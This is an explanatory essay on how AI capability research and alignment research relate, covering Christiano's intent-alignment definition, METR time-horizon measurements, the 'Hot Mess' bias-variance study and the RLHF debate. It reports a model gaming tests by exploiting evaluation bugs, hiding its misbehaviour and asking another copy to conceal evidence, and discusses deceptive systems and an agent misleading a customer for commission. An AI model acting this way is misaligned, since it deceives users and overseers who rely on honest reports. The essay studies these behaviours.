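# Capability research and AI safety: how each affects the other

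## Why capability is treated as a separate part of making AI go well

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online. Whether such a system is trying to do what people want is a separate question from whether it is able to. AI safety, the field that works to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has given much of its attention to what systems try to do. AI research as a whole is far larger and is mostly about capability.

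Capability, or competence, is how well a system can carry out a task when it is trying to. A chess program set to let a child win is as capable as it was before, and a language model that refuses to explain lock-picking may still be able to explain it. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Both are defined by their aim because work done for one purpose often serves the other.

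### What raises capability, and how researchers measure it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which the network makes a prediction and an algorithm compares it with the right answer, then adjusts each number slightly to improve the next prediction. More computing power, or compute, lets developers train larger networks for longer. Better algorithms produce a more capable network from the same compute, and more or cleaner data helps the network learn more. In the first long stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train it on narrower goals, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can also leave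 the network unchanged and give it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, or let it use more compute on each answer.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, fits eight growth curves to four measures of capability. On three of the four, progress since 2023 had sped up. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models begins with a one-off jump and then rises roughly two to three times as fast. But within the same few months, developers had also begun to use more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the curves do not show how much each change contributed.

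Two measures come up often. The first is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned at the time that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that length.

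The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks METR chooses. METR (2026) reported that when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons still rose over time with the new tasks, but a single horizon is not an exact measurement.

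The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed through work on school examinations. In Epoch AI's description of the method for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all these values together makes it possible to compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

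A single score makes capability look more uniform than it is. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses a benchmark called WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. This was a weak test, however, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Systems may have improved much less at tasks where nobody can easily check the result. Both headline measures also record only success at tasks, not what a system would aim for if left to choose.

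### Christiano's definition of alignment

The usual account of the other half, alignment, comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which Paul Christiano wrote while he was a researcher at OpenAI. It calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when “A is trying to do what H wants it to do”. Christiano had earlier used the term “AI control problem”, following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Control covers every way of coping with a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, including shutting the system in a secure box. Alignment, for Christiano, means avoiding the difference in the first place. Other writers use “alignment” more broadly, for nearly everything that would make an advanced system's effects good, so the narrow notion is now usually called intent alignment. Christiano used that name himself in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

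Christiano gives the example of a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can to do what a person, H, wants. She may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it but not realise that H would mind. If her work is to build AI systems, she may build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano counts her as aligned in all these cases because his definition of alignment concerns only motives. Learning more about the world and about H would help her make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, without changing her motives.

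An example from the same post shows how much this leaves out. H prefers oranges, but the assistant believes that H likes apples and buys apples. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, so she is not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, she is trying to do whatever H wants but has a false belief about what that is. Christiano adopts the *de dicto* reading, which excludes mistakes about H's tastes from the alignment problem, along with moral and psychological mistakes in general. An aligned system would still have reason to correct these mistakes. It would decide whether to ask H by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. It could also get that decision wrong and still be aligned.

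Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise. One weak point is the word “trying”, because a system's aim need not be whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but it would be wrong to infer that a given person is trying to leave as many as possible. “What H wants” is even weaker, in his view, and working out what it means is part of the problem. The notion also stops applying at very low levels of capability, because an assistant who cannot recognise H or communicate with H is hardly aligned or misaligned with anybody. He was betting that further research would uncover a sharper underlying concept.

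### The three parts of making AI go well

*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), a post presenting a talk from EA Global, an effective altruism conference, placed this definition in a larger scheme. It divides the goal of making AI go well into three parts: making AI competent, making AI aligned, and coping with the impacts of AI.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarised the talk in the Alignment Newsletter. By his account, Christiano places under competence much that others class as safety, including understanding humans well and most work on reliability and robustness (whether a system keeps performing when conditions change). Coping with impacts covers the problems that remain when AI systems do what their operators ask, and much of this is policy work. Alignment also involves policy, because aligned systems may cost more to build than unaligned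 ones. Christiano calls this extra cost the alignment tax, and someone has to persuade developers to pay it or help them agree to do so.

Christiano divides alignment further for systems that learn. Outer alignment is finding a training objective that encourages aligned behaviour, and inner alignment is making sure that the trained system robustly pursues that objective. Robustness is therefore part of both alignment and competence. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, distinguishes the two by what has to be robust. If a system's good motives might fail in an unfamiliar situation, the problem is one of alignment, and preventing it may require techniques such as verification and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause failure). If the system keeps its good motives but its skill fails, the problem is one of competence.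 Shah also suspected that the scheme would suit learning systems better than, say, a powerful engine for logical deduction. This doubt has mattered less than it might have because the systems developers have built since then do learn.

### A booking agent

An example shows how the three branches differ. A traveller asks an AI agent, a system that can browse and pay on her behalf, to book the cheapest Friday flight to San José that lands before 6 p.m. She is going to a wedding in Costa Rica.

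Suppose the agent, while looking for the flight she wants, confuses two cities and sends her to San Jose in California. By Christiano's definition the agent is aligned, for the same reason that the assistant with the apples is, and its failure is one of competence. The same would be true if it found the right city but wrongly assumed that she would accept two changes of plane to save thirty dollars. Better data about airports would fix the first error, and better knowledge of travellers would fix the second.

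Now suppose that the agent knows which city she means. The booking company trained it with a reward for every dollar of commission, and the agent has come to pursue commission. It picks a flight that costs two hundred dollars more than the cheapest one, from an airline that pays the company well, and describes it to her as the best available. Nothing is wrong with its skill. Extra skill would in fact make things worse for her, since an agent with a finer understanding of its customers could judge more exactly how much each of them will overpay without complaint. The repair has to reach what the agent is aiming at. (Christiano's remark about evolution applies here. A reward for commission makes this aim likely, but one would have to study the agent to know that it had taken hold.)

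In another version, the agent books exactly the flight the traveller wanted, at the lowest price. To get that price, it placed free 24-hour holds on forty seats while it compared them. Thousands of other agents did the same for other customers that evening, so people searching by hand found full planes and higher fares. If the traveller would have objected had she known, the agent overlooked a side effect that mattered to her, and the case belongs under competence. If she would not have minded, the agent did what its operator wanted and did it well, and the harm fell on strangers. Airlines could charge for holds, or a regulator could limit them, which is the sort of work Christiano places under coping with impacts.

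It is easy to tell which repair is needed here because the story states the agent's goal. The traveller sees only a wrong ticket, so she often cannot tell whether the agent was incompetent or had the wrong goal. Critics raise this as one objection to separating capability from goals.

### Reasons for keeping them apart

Christiano's 2018 post gives two reasons for the narrow definition. He thought the problems it leaves out were likely to need entirely different techniques and were much less urgent.

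The booking agent example supports the point about techniques fairly well. To fix the confusion over airports, a developer can define success, measure it and train until the score goes up, as capability research generally does. This method fails for the commission-seeking agent because the score caused the problem, and a higher score would mean more commission. The developer needs a way to specify an objective that reflects what travellers want, and a way to check that the agent has adopted that objective rather than one that merely coincided with it during training. These are the outer and inner problems again, and a bigger network does not solve either by itself.

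According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano saw two technical ways to reduce what developers give up by building aligned systems instead of unaligned ones. Researchers could make methods that are already easy to align more competent, or they could find out how to align the methods that everyone is using. He preferred the latter, and hoped for a general way to make a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, alignable. Every later improvement to those algorithms would then carry over to the aligned version without extra work. This plan assumes that capability and alignment can be worked on separately, with capability researchers continuing their work and safety researchers supplying the one component that the others are not producing.

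The claim about urgency rests on a prediction of how a well-motivated system would behave. Shah argues that the major technical problem for long-term safety is giving powerful systems the right motivation, because such systems will hopefully check with people before they take unusual and irreversible actions. If they do, gaps in their skill matter less. An agent that is unsure which San José to book, for example, would ask and avoid the mistake. Good motives may also be more attainable than perfect skill, since helpful human assistants are familiar but nobody has met one who always finds the best action. Small shortfalls in skill tend to produce small errors, whereas a powerful system that pursues the wrong goal may do harm deliberately and resist correction.

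This argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with a decent employee, and neither Christiano's posts nor Shah's summaries report an experiment that tests it. Christiano soon withdrew the sentence about urgency. He had come to think it wrong to use a definition to raise the priority of some research and lower that of other research, and he said it was not obvious that alignment deserved priority over the problems his definition excluded. He still held that the problems are different in kind and that people should be able to discuss them separately and compare their value. This claim is easier to defend, because the division can be useful even if the original ranking is mistaken.

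The remaining reason is that one more researcher would add little to capability research but might add a lot to alignment, which is a small field. Most AI research already aims at capability, and it would continue without help from people who worry about safety. A booking company loses customers when its agent sends them to the wrong country, so it pays engineers to fix that. It has much less incentive to fix an agent that quietly overcharges, and may even have an incentive not to. Effective altruists call this an argument from neglectedness. Someone can accept it and still think that capability matters as much as alignment, or more.

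The argument holds for coding skill, but it may not hold at all for some of the other abilities that Christiano counts as competence. Commercial effort is uneven, and the pattern Epoch AI found suggests that it goes to skills where a machine can mark the answers, such as programming and mathematics, which laboratories have explicitly targeted. Christiano also counts understanding what a person would want on reflection as competence, and nobody has an answer key for that. The large sums that companies spend on capability therefore don't mean that they are buying every ability a beneficial system would need.

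### Why competence stays on the list

Christiano's tree includes capability alongside alignment, even if others will take care of capability, because the goal at the top is for AI to go well, which requires more than avoiding disaster. As his examples show, a well-meaning AI system that can do little won't help anyone cure a disease or catch a flight.

Incompetence can also be dangerous. The most serious of the assistant's possible mistakes is building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Although her motives are excellent, the result could be as bad as if they had been terrible. Similarly, the hope that an aligned system will consult people before doing anything irreversible depends on the system recognising which actions are irreversible and which ones people would care about, and that takes knowledge of the world and of human beings. Good motives can therefore provide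 the safety expected of them only if the system has some minimum of competence.

Past that minimum, more competence does not reliably bring more safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how each line of research affects existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out. A system below a certain level of ability poses no existential threat, whatever its aims. A program whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips, the kind of misaligned system Christiano described on AXRP, is harmless if it can barely operate a web browser. As AI becomes more able, a system with bad aims or a bad user can do more damage. Research that makes AI more competent may therefore increase the risk of extinction on balance, even though the best outcomes require competent AI.

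Critch and Krueger call AI in the dangerous range "prepotent", meaning that its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could not stop. They argue that people can survive only within a narrow band of temperatures, atmospheres and food supplies, and that most of the states a powerful process could push the planet into lie outside that band. A prepotent system could therefore kill everyone without being hostile, simply because nobody had taken care to keep its effects inside the band. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how likely anyone is to build such a system. But it explains why someone whose only goal was to prevent extinction might be wary of capability research that someone who wanted AI to do as much good as possible would welcome.

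ARCHES also raises a difficulty that alignment in Christiano's sense would not remove. His definition pairs one system with one operator. Critch and Krueger prefer to speak of delegation, in which one or more people hand tasks to one or more systems, and a single person with a single system is only the simplest case. When many systems act for many people, each can serve its own principal faithfully while their combined effects harm everyone. On Christiano's tree, these harms belong under coping with impacts. Researchers who focus on the single pair tend to expect courts, regulators and competition authorities to deal with the rest, and they expect a solution for one pair to help those institutions greatly. Critch and Krueger also want technical research on cases with more than one person or system. The booking agents are a mild example. Making each one perfectly loyal to its own traveller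 would not reduce the hoarding of seats, and faster, more skilful agents would hoard more of them.

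## Telling a lack of ability from a wrong aim

Christiano's division works best when an aim is definite and an observer can discover it, which is often not possible with the traveller who has the wrong ticket. Commenters on his 2018 post questioned whether aims are definite and discoverable, and people who test language models have since met the same difficulty in their data.

### Motivation and competence

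In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah compared Christiano's division with an older one, which he called definition and optimisation. In the older scheme, researchers define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get a machine to produce it. Shah read Christiano as proposing to split the work into motivation and competence instead.

Shah thought the older scheme was fragile because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition could therefore produce a terrible result. He expected slightly wrong motivation to do less damage, though he admitted that this depends a lot on what "slightly" means. Christiano's division also leaves room for a system to consult people as it works. Shah saw its informality as its main drawback, since the older scheme can use the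 mathematics of expected utility, in which an agent picks the action with the best average score.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes often about AI safety, liked the division as a way to break up a large problem. He objected that it classes some urgent problems as matters of competence, which implies that they matter less. His main example was the protection of human values. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai saw no reason to think that human values would hold up better in unfamiliar situations. A well-meaning AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could offer them pleasures more addictive than any video game, or write persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments when they ask for help making a case. Other AI systems might manipulate people on purpose. By Christiano's definition, an assistant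 that fails to prevent these harms is still aligned, as long as it means well.

Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai agreed that this is easy to realise but said that actually helping is much harder. He also doubted that a system could recognise an irreversible action without already knowing a good deal about what people value. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that all her resources should go into stopping the colonisation of space, so almost any other use of them would do permanent harm by her values. A system with very little idea of its operator's values could safely call hardly any action reversible. Shah was less hopeful about manipulation. He agreed that defending against it probably takes great competence,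 which a system might not have time to acquire, but he thought the problem was further off.

Christiano accepted that the problem is real and said it deserved its own name. He ranked alignment higher based on a rough estimate. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI in the period he was considering, about 20 years, at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future. A third of 20%, spread over 20 years, is an expected loss of about 0.3% of that value a year. Work on how society's values change seemed to him perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Someone with different guesses could reverse the ranking. Dai's objection is a good reason not to judge a problem's importance by the label "competence", but it doesn't undermine the distinction between lacking ability and having the wrong aim.

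### What "trying" refers to

Dai's other objection is to the distinction itself. He imagined a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help, connected to a superintelligent question-answering machine, or oracle. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle working towards something disastrous. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the disaster. Dai pointed out that once the oracle starts on its answer, the combined system is no longer trying to do what its operator wants.

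Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Dai took this to mean that a system can be called aligned only with respect to particular situations. A developer would then have to specify those situations and keep the system out of others. If the imitation's poor judgement leads it into a situation where the system is not aligned, a lack of competence has caused a failure of alignment.

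Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, developed this point in a later review of Christiano's post. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behavior. If the program assumes that people always act in their own interest, and it watches a smoker who wants to quit, it will conclude that she values cigarettes and buy her more. One could describe the program as trying to do what she wants but having a false belief about what that is, like Christiano's assistant with the apples, or equally as pursuing something she does not want. Both descriptions fit the same code, so Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on how an observer interprets a program as well as on the program itself.

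Kosoy also argued that a well-intentioned system could make a catastrophic mistake through a sophisticated plan. In her scenario, an AI called Alpha comes to believe that it lives in a simulation run by another AI, and takes an irreversible step that makes sense only if this is true. Shah replied by appealing to corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people and not obstructing it. Christiano had argued that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more so, which would give developers a broad target. Shah thought this scenario was possible but would be surprising, especially if developers train for corrigibility. If Alpha can predict that its user would forbid the step and takes it anyway, it is not corrigible, and it would be hard to call it aligned.

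Kosoy answered that Alpha might fail to predict the refusal, because the user in the imagined simulation would have agreed. She also thought that bringing in corrigibility meant conceding that intent alignment is not enough. Shah said that early advanced systems might never think about simulations, and he saw no argument that this failure was more likely than a system optimising for the wrong thing. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large and takes a long time to fix.

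Shah is probably right that this scenario is unlikely, but Kosoy points out a real gap in the defence. Corrigibility prevents only the mistakes that the system can predict the user would object to. It does not prevent mistakes caused by a false belief that also distorts the system's picture of the user, and avoiding such beliefs depends on competence.

### Staying skilled in unfamiliar conditions

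Shah's distinction between motives that fail in unfamiliar conditions and skill that fails there makes Dai's point about situations easier to handle. Keeping one's skill in such conditions is usually called capability robustness. If the booking agent clicks the wrong buttons on an airline website with an unfamiliar layout, its capability was not robust. Suppose instead that the cheapest flight always paid the highest commission during training. If the agent then handles the new site perfectly but picks the flight with the highest commission instead of the cheapest, its skill carried over but the intended aim did not.

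In the standard illustration, researchers trained an agent on a simple platform game where a coin always lay at the far right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could tell the two aims apart only by moving the coin. A tester who only counted the coins the agent collected on the new levels might have concluded that it was bad at the game.

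A loss of skill is usually easier to notice than a wrong aim pursued skilfully. Some writers still count capability robustness as part of fully solving alignment, because people need a system that keeps serving them in situations nobody foresaw.

### Three time horizons for one model

No experiment on software tasks separates ability from aim as cleanly as moving the coin does. Developers train models to write code by rewarding them when the code passes automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It is hard to classify as either a lack of ability or a wrong aim. Finding the flaw takes skill, but the model has not done the task, and nobody can tell from the result alone whether it could have.

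METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. It counted a run as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

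METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures, so it had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Its usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range METR's tasks can measure. Excluding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

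Each choice depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. If cheating counts as failure, the resulting figure is a fair guide to how often a user would get legitimate work, but it may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut may have been able to solve the task. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for solving a problem when it only found a way to pass the test. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The remaining runs may also be a skewed sample, if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. In addition, the definition of capability assumes that a system is trying to do the task, but in the runs that METR discarded, the model was trying to do something else.

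METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Some of the evidence bears on the model's aim. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. A system that had misread the rules would have no reason to hide what it did, so concealment points towards a wrong aim. But METR believes that cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task, which would be expected if some of the cheating came from misunderstanding. The explanation may differ from run to run.

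METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore no easier to interpret than a high one, because it could come from a better aim or from greater skill at hiding a bad aim.

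### Bias and variance

Another way to look for an aim is to run a system many times on the same task and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They conducted the research mostly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set, is what they call error-incoherence:

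Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average. Its error is also 9, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 10 and 16 averages 13, so bias and variance each contribute 9, and its error-incoherence is one half.

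Answers to multiple-choice questions are not numbers, so there the researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to each option. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), which measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

Average error = D(right answer ‖ average prediction) + average of D(average prediction ‖ single prediction)

The first term replaces Bias² and the second replaces variance. In textbook uses of the formula, one retrains a model many times to see how much its answers vary. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question, with fresh randomness and sometimes with different worked examples in the prompt.

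The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the summer of 2025 or earlier and much weaker than today's best models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured how far that result was from passing them all.

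The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although both halves were about equally accurate.

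Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. As models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed as scattered as before or became more so, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks of several sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, meaning that they learned where to head sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

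Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because such an agent usually cannot undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues take the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant, becomes absorbed in French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They treat reward hacking as an exception. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, along with variance, but not the second, because a more capable model only gets better at meeting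 the flawed objective. They believe their own tasks contained no serious flaw of this kind, so the experiments don't measure the second gap, which matters most for a case like GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Objections to the bias-variance split

RobertM posted a hostile reply on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). His most important point is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, where a system is not inclined to do the right thing. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target consistently because they were poor imitators, and nobody would call them misaligned. The formula sorts errors by consistency, and either kind of bias can produce consistent errors.

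Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it does not answer the objection. The pupil with faulty arithmetic and the commission-seeking booking agent both err consistently, yet a developer would correct them in quite different ways.

RobertM also complained that a ratio does not show how large the error is. A model with tiny bias and only slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent, though it almost never fails. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, but thought it still better to face a system whose errors do not add up to a consistent goal. They also disagreed about deceptive systems, which behave well under observation in order to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein said that such a system's errors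 count as bias, because it consistently brings about the wrong outcome. That is true for an observer who sees the outcome, but RobertM worried that the system would look friendly during the measurement, with only scattered errors, and that the bias would appear after testing had ended.

The two sides interpret the same results on model size differently. Sohl-Dickstein counted two settings out of three in which greater intelligence went with more incoherent errors: the optimiser experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The third setting, which measured actual language models, had mixed results, so there is little evidence that scale makes their errors less coherent. The researchers' side also conceded that the term "coherence" had misled readers, and the revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein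 apologised for a hasty blog post about the work.

In the comments on RobertM's post, David Johnston defended the study's relevance with the example of the platform game. An agent that keeps its skill but has the wrong aim should fail the same way each time, as the game's agent did when it kept running right. If very capable models fail erratically instead, that is evidence against the fear that skill will carry over to new situations better than good aims do. Johnston was unsure how strong this evidence is, and it is weaker still if a model may be deceptive, but the reasoning is sound for systems that are not hiding anything.

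Even the finding about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

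*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers a more constructive criticism. A model may take in a safety-relevant fact early on and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for the fact, even though a single question or search would have found it. Or it may be aware of the fact and do the harmful thing anyway because its values are wrong. The post proposes two tests to distinguish these failures. If the model behaves well when the fact is repeated just before the decision, it had lost track of it. If the model asks for more information when explicitly given the chance, and then avoids the harm, it had failed to look. If it still does the harmful thing in both tests, the problem is its values. The author expects lost context to explain most of the incoherence in the study, but had not run the tests.

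These interventions serve roughly the same purpose for language models as moving the coin did for the game, and a tester could try them on reward hacking. She could repeat the rule against exploiting the test environment just before GPT-5.6 Sol submits its work. If the model still cheated, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. If it stopped, the reminder might have corrected a misunderstanding, or it might only have alerted the model that someone was checking, since METR observed that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation it was in.

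## How safety research can make AI more capable

A test that shows whether a model misbehaves because of a misunderstanding or because of bad aims could also help developers make the model more capable. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheats because it loses track of the rules, OpenAI can fix that fault and sell a model that is better at programming. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such a side effect a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capability that comes from work meant to improve safety.

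Safety researchers can cause these capability gains by making models more useful, working out what goes on inside them, measuring them, or leaving safety research to build them. People in the field mostly accept that this happens but disagree a lot about how much it matters, and their longest argument is about one training method.

### From safety project to product

Many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a formula. A reader can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to define a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes advantage of this. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In its usual form:

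P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time-horizon curve. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A leads by one point. Once the predictions fit people's choices, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The reward model can score millions of outputs that no person has looked at, so a fairly small number of human judgements can guide training on many more outputs.

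Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and started the project at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The first experiments, on simulated robots and Atari games, were surprisingly successful. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. After a follow-up paper made the method more or less production-ready, some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, began using it in products.

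Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. People often can't judge the consequences of an action, and a deceptive system might behave well until nobody could stop it. He wanted to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Those methods also learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought learning this way was impractical. He hoped that a working example would change their minds and motivate work on the harder problems.

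RLHF also made models much nicer to use. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It is debatable whether this is a gain in capability. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text, but it could already carry out many instructions if the user found the right wording, so RLHF arguably drew out abilities the model already had. Christiano similarly thinks RLHF adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous and speeds up progress indirectly, because more useful systems make more money.

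### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF early in 2023. In a footnote added later, he guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These estimates cover his part in OpenAI's early language models as well as RLHF.

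He guessed so low because RLHF had not mattered much commercially. Imitation learning, which trains a model on good answers written by people, worked nearly as well, and developers had cruder fixes for the obvious problems. RLHF would matter more over time, but by then somebody else would have developed it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He estimated that the chatbot had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he considered almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others had been about to do the same, because Anthropic was the only other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka said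 nobody else had done it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano answered that Habryka had the wrong cause. OpenAI had already released two improved versions of GPT-3, one tuned on good examples and one tuned with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. He thought it mattered much more that ordinary users could chat with ChatGPT directly, that anyone could easily try it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that someone who credits $10 billion to ChatGPT, and comparable sums to GPT-3, to Google's decisions and to Microsoft's willingness to invest, soon explains far more variation in AI investment than there is.

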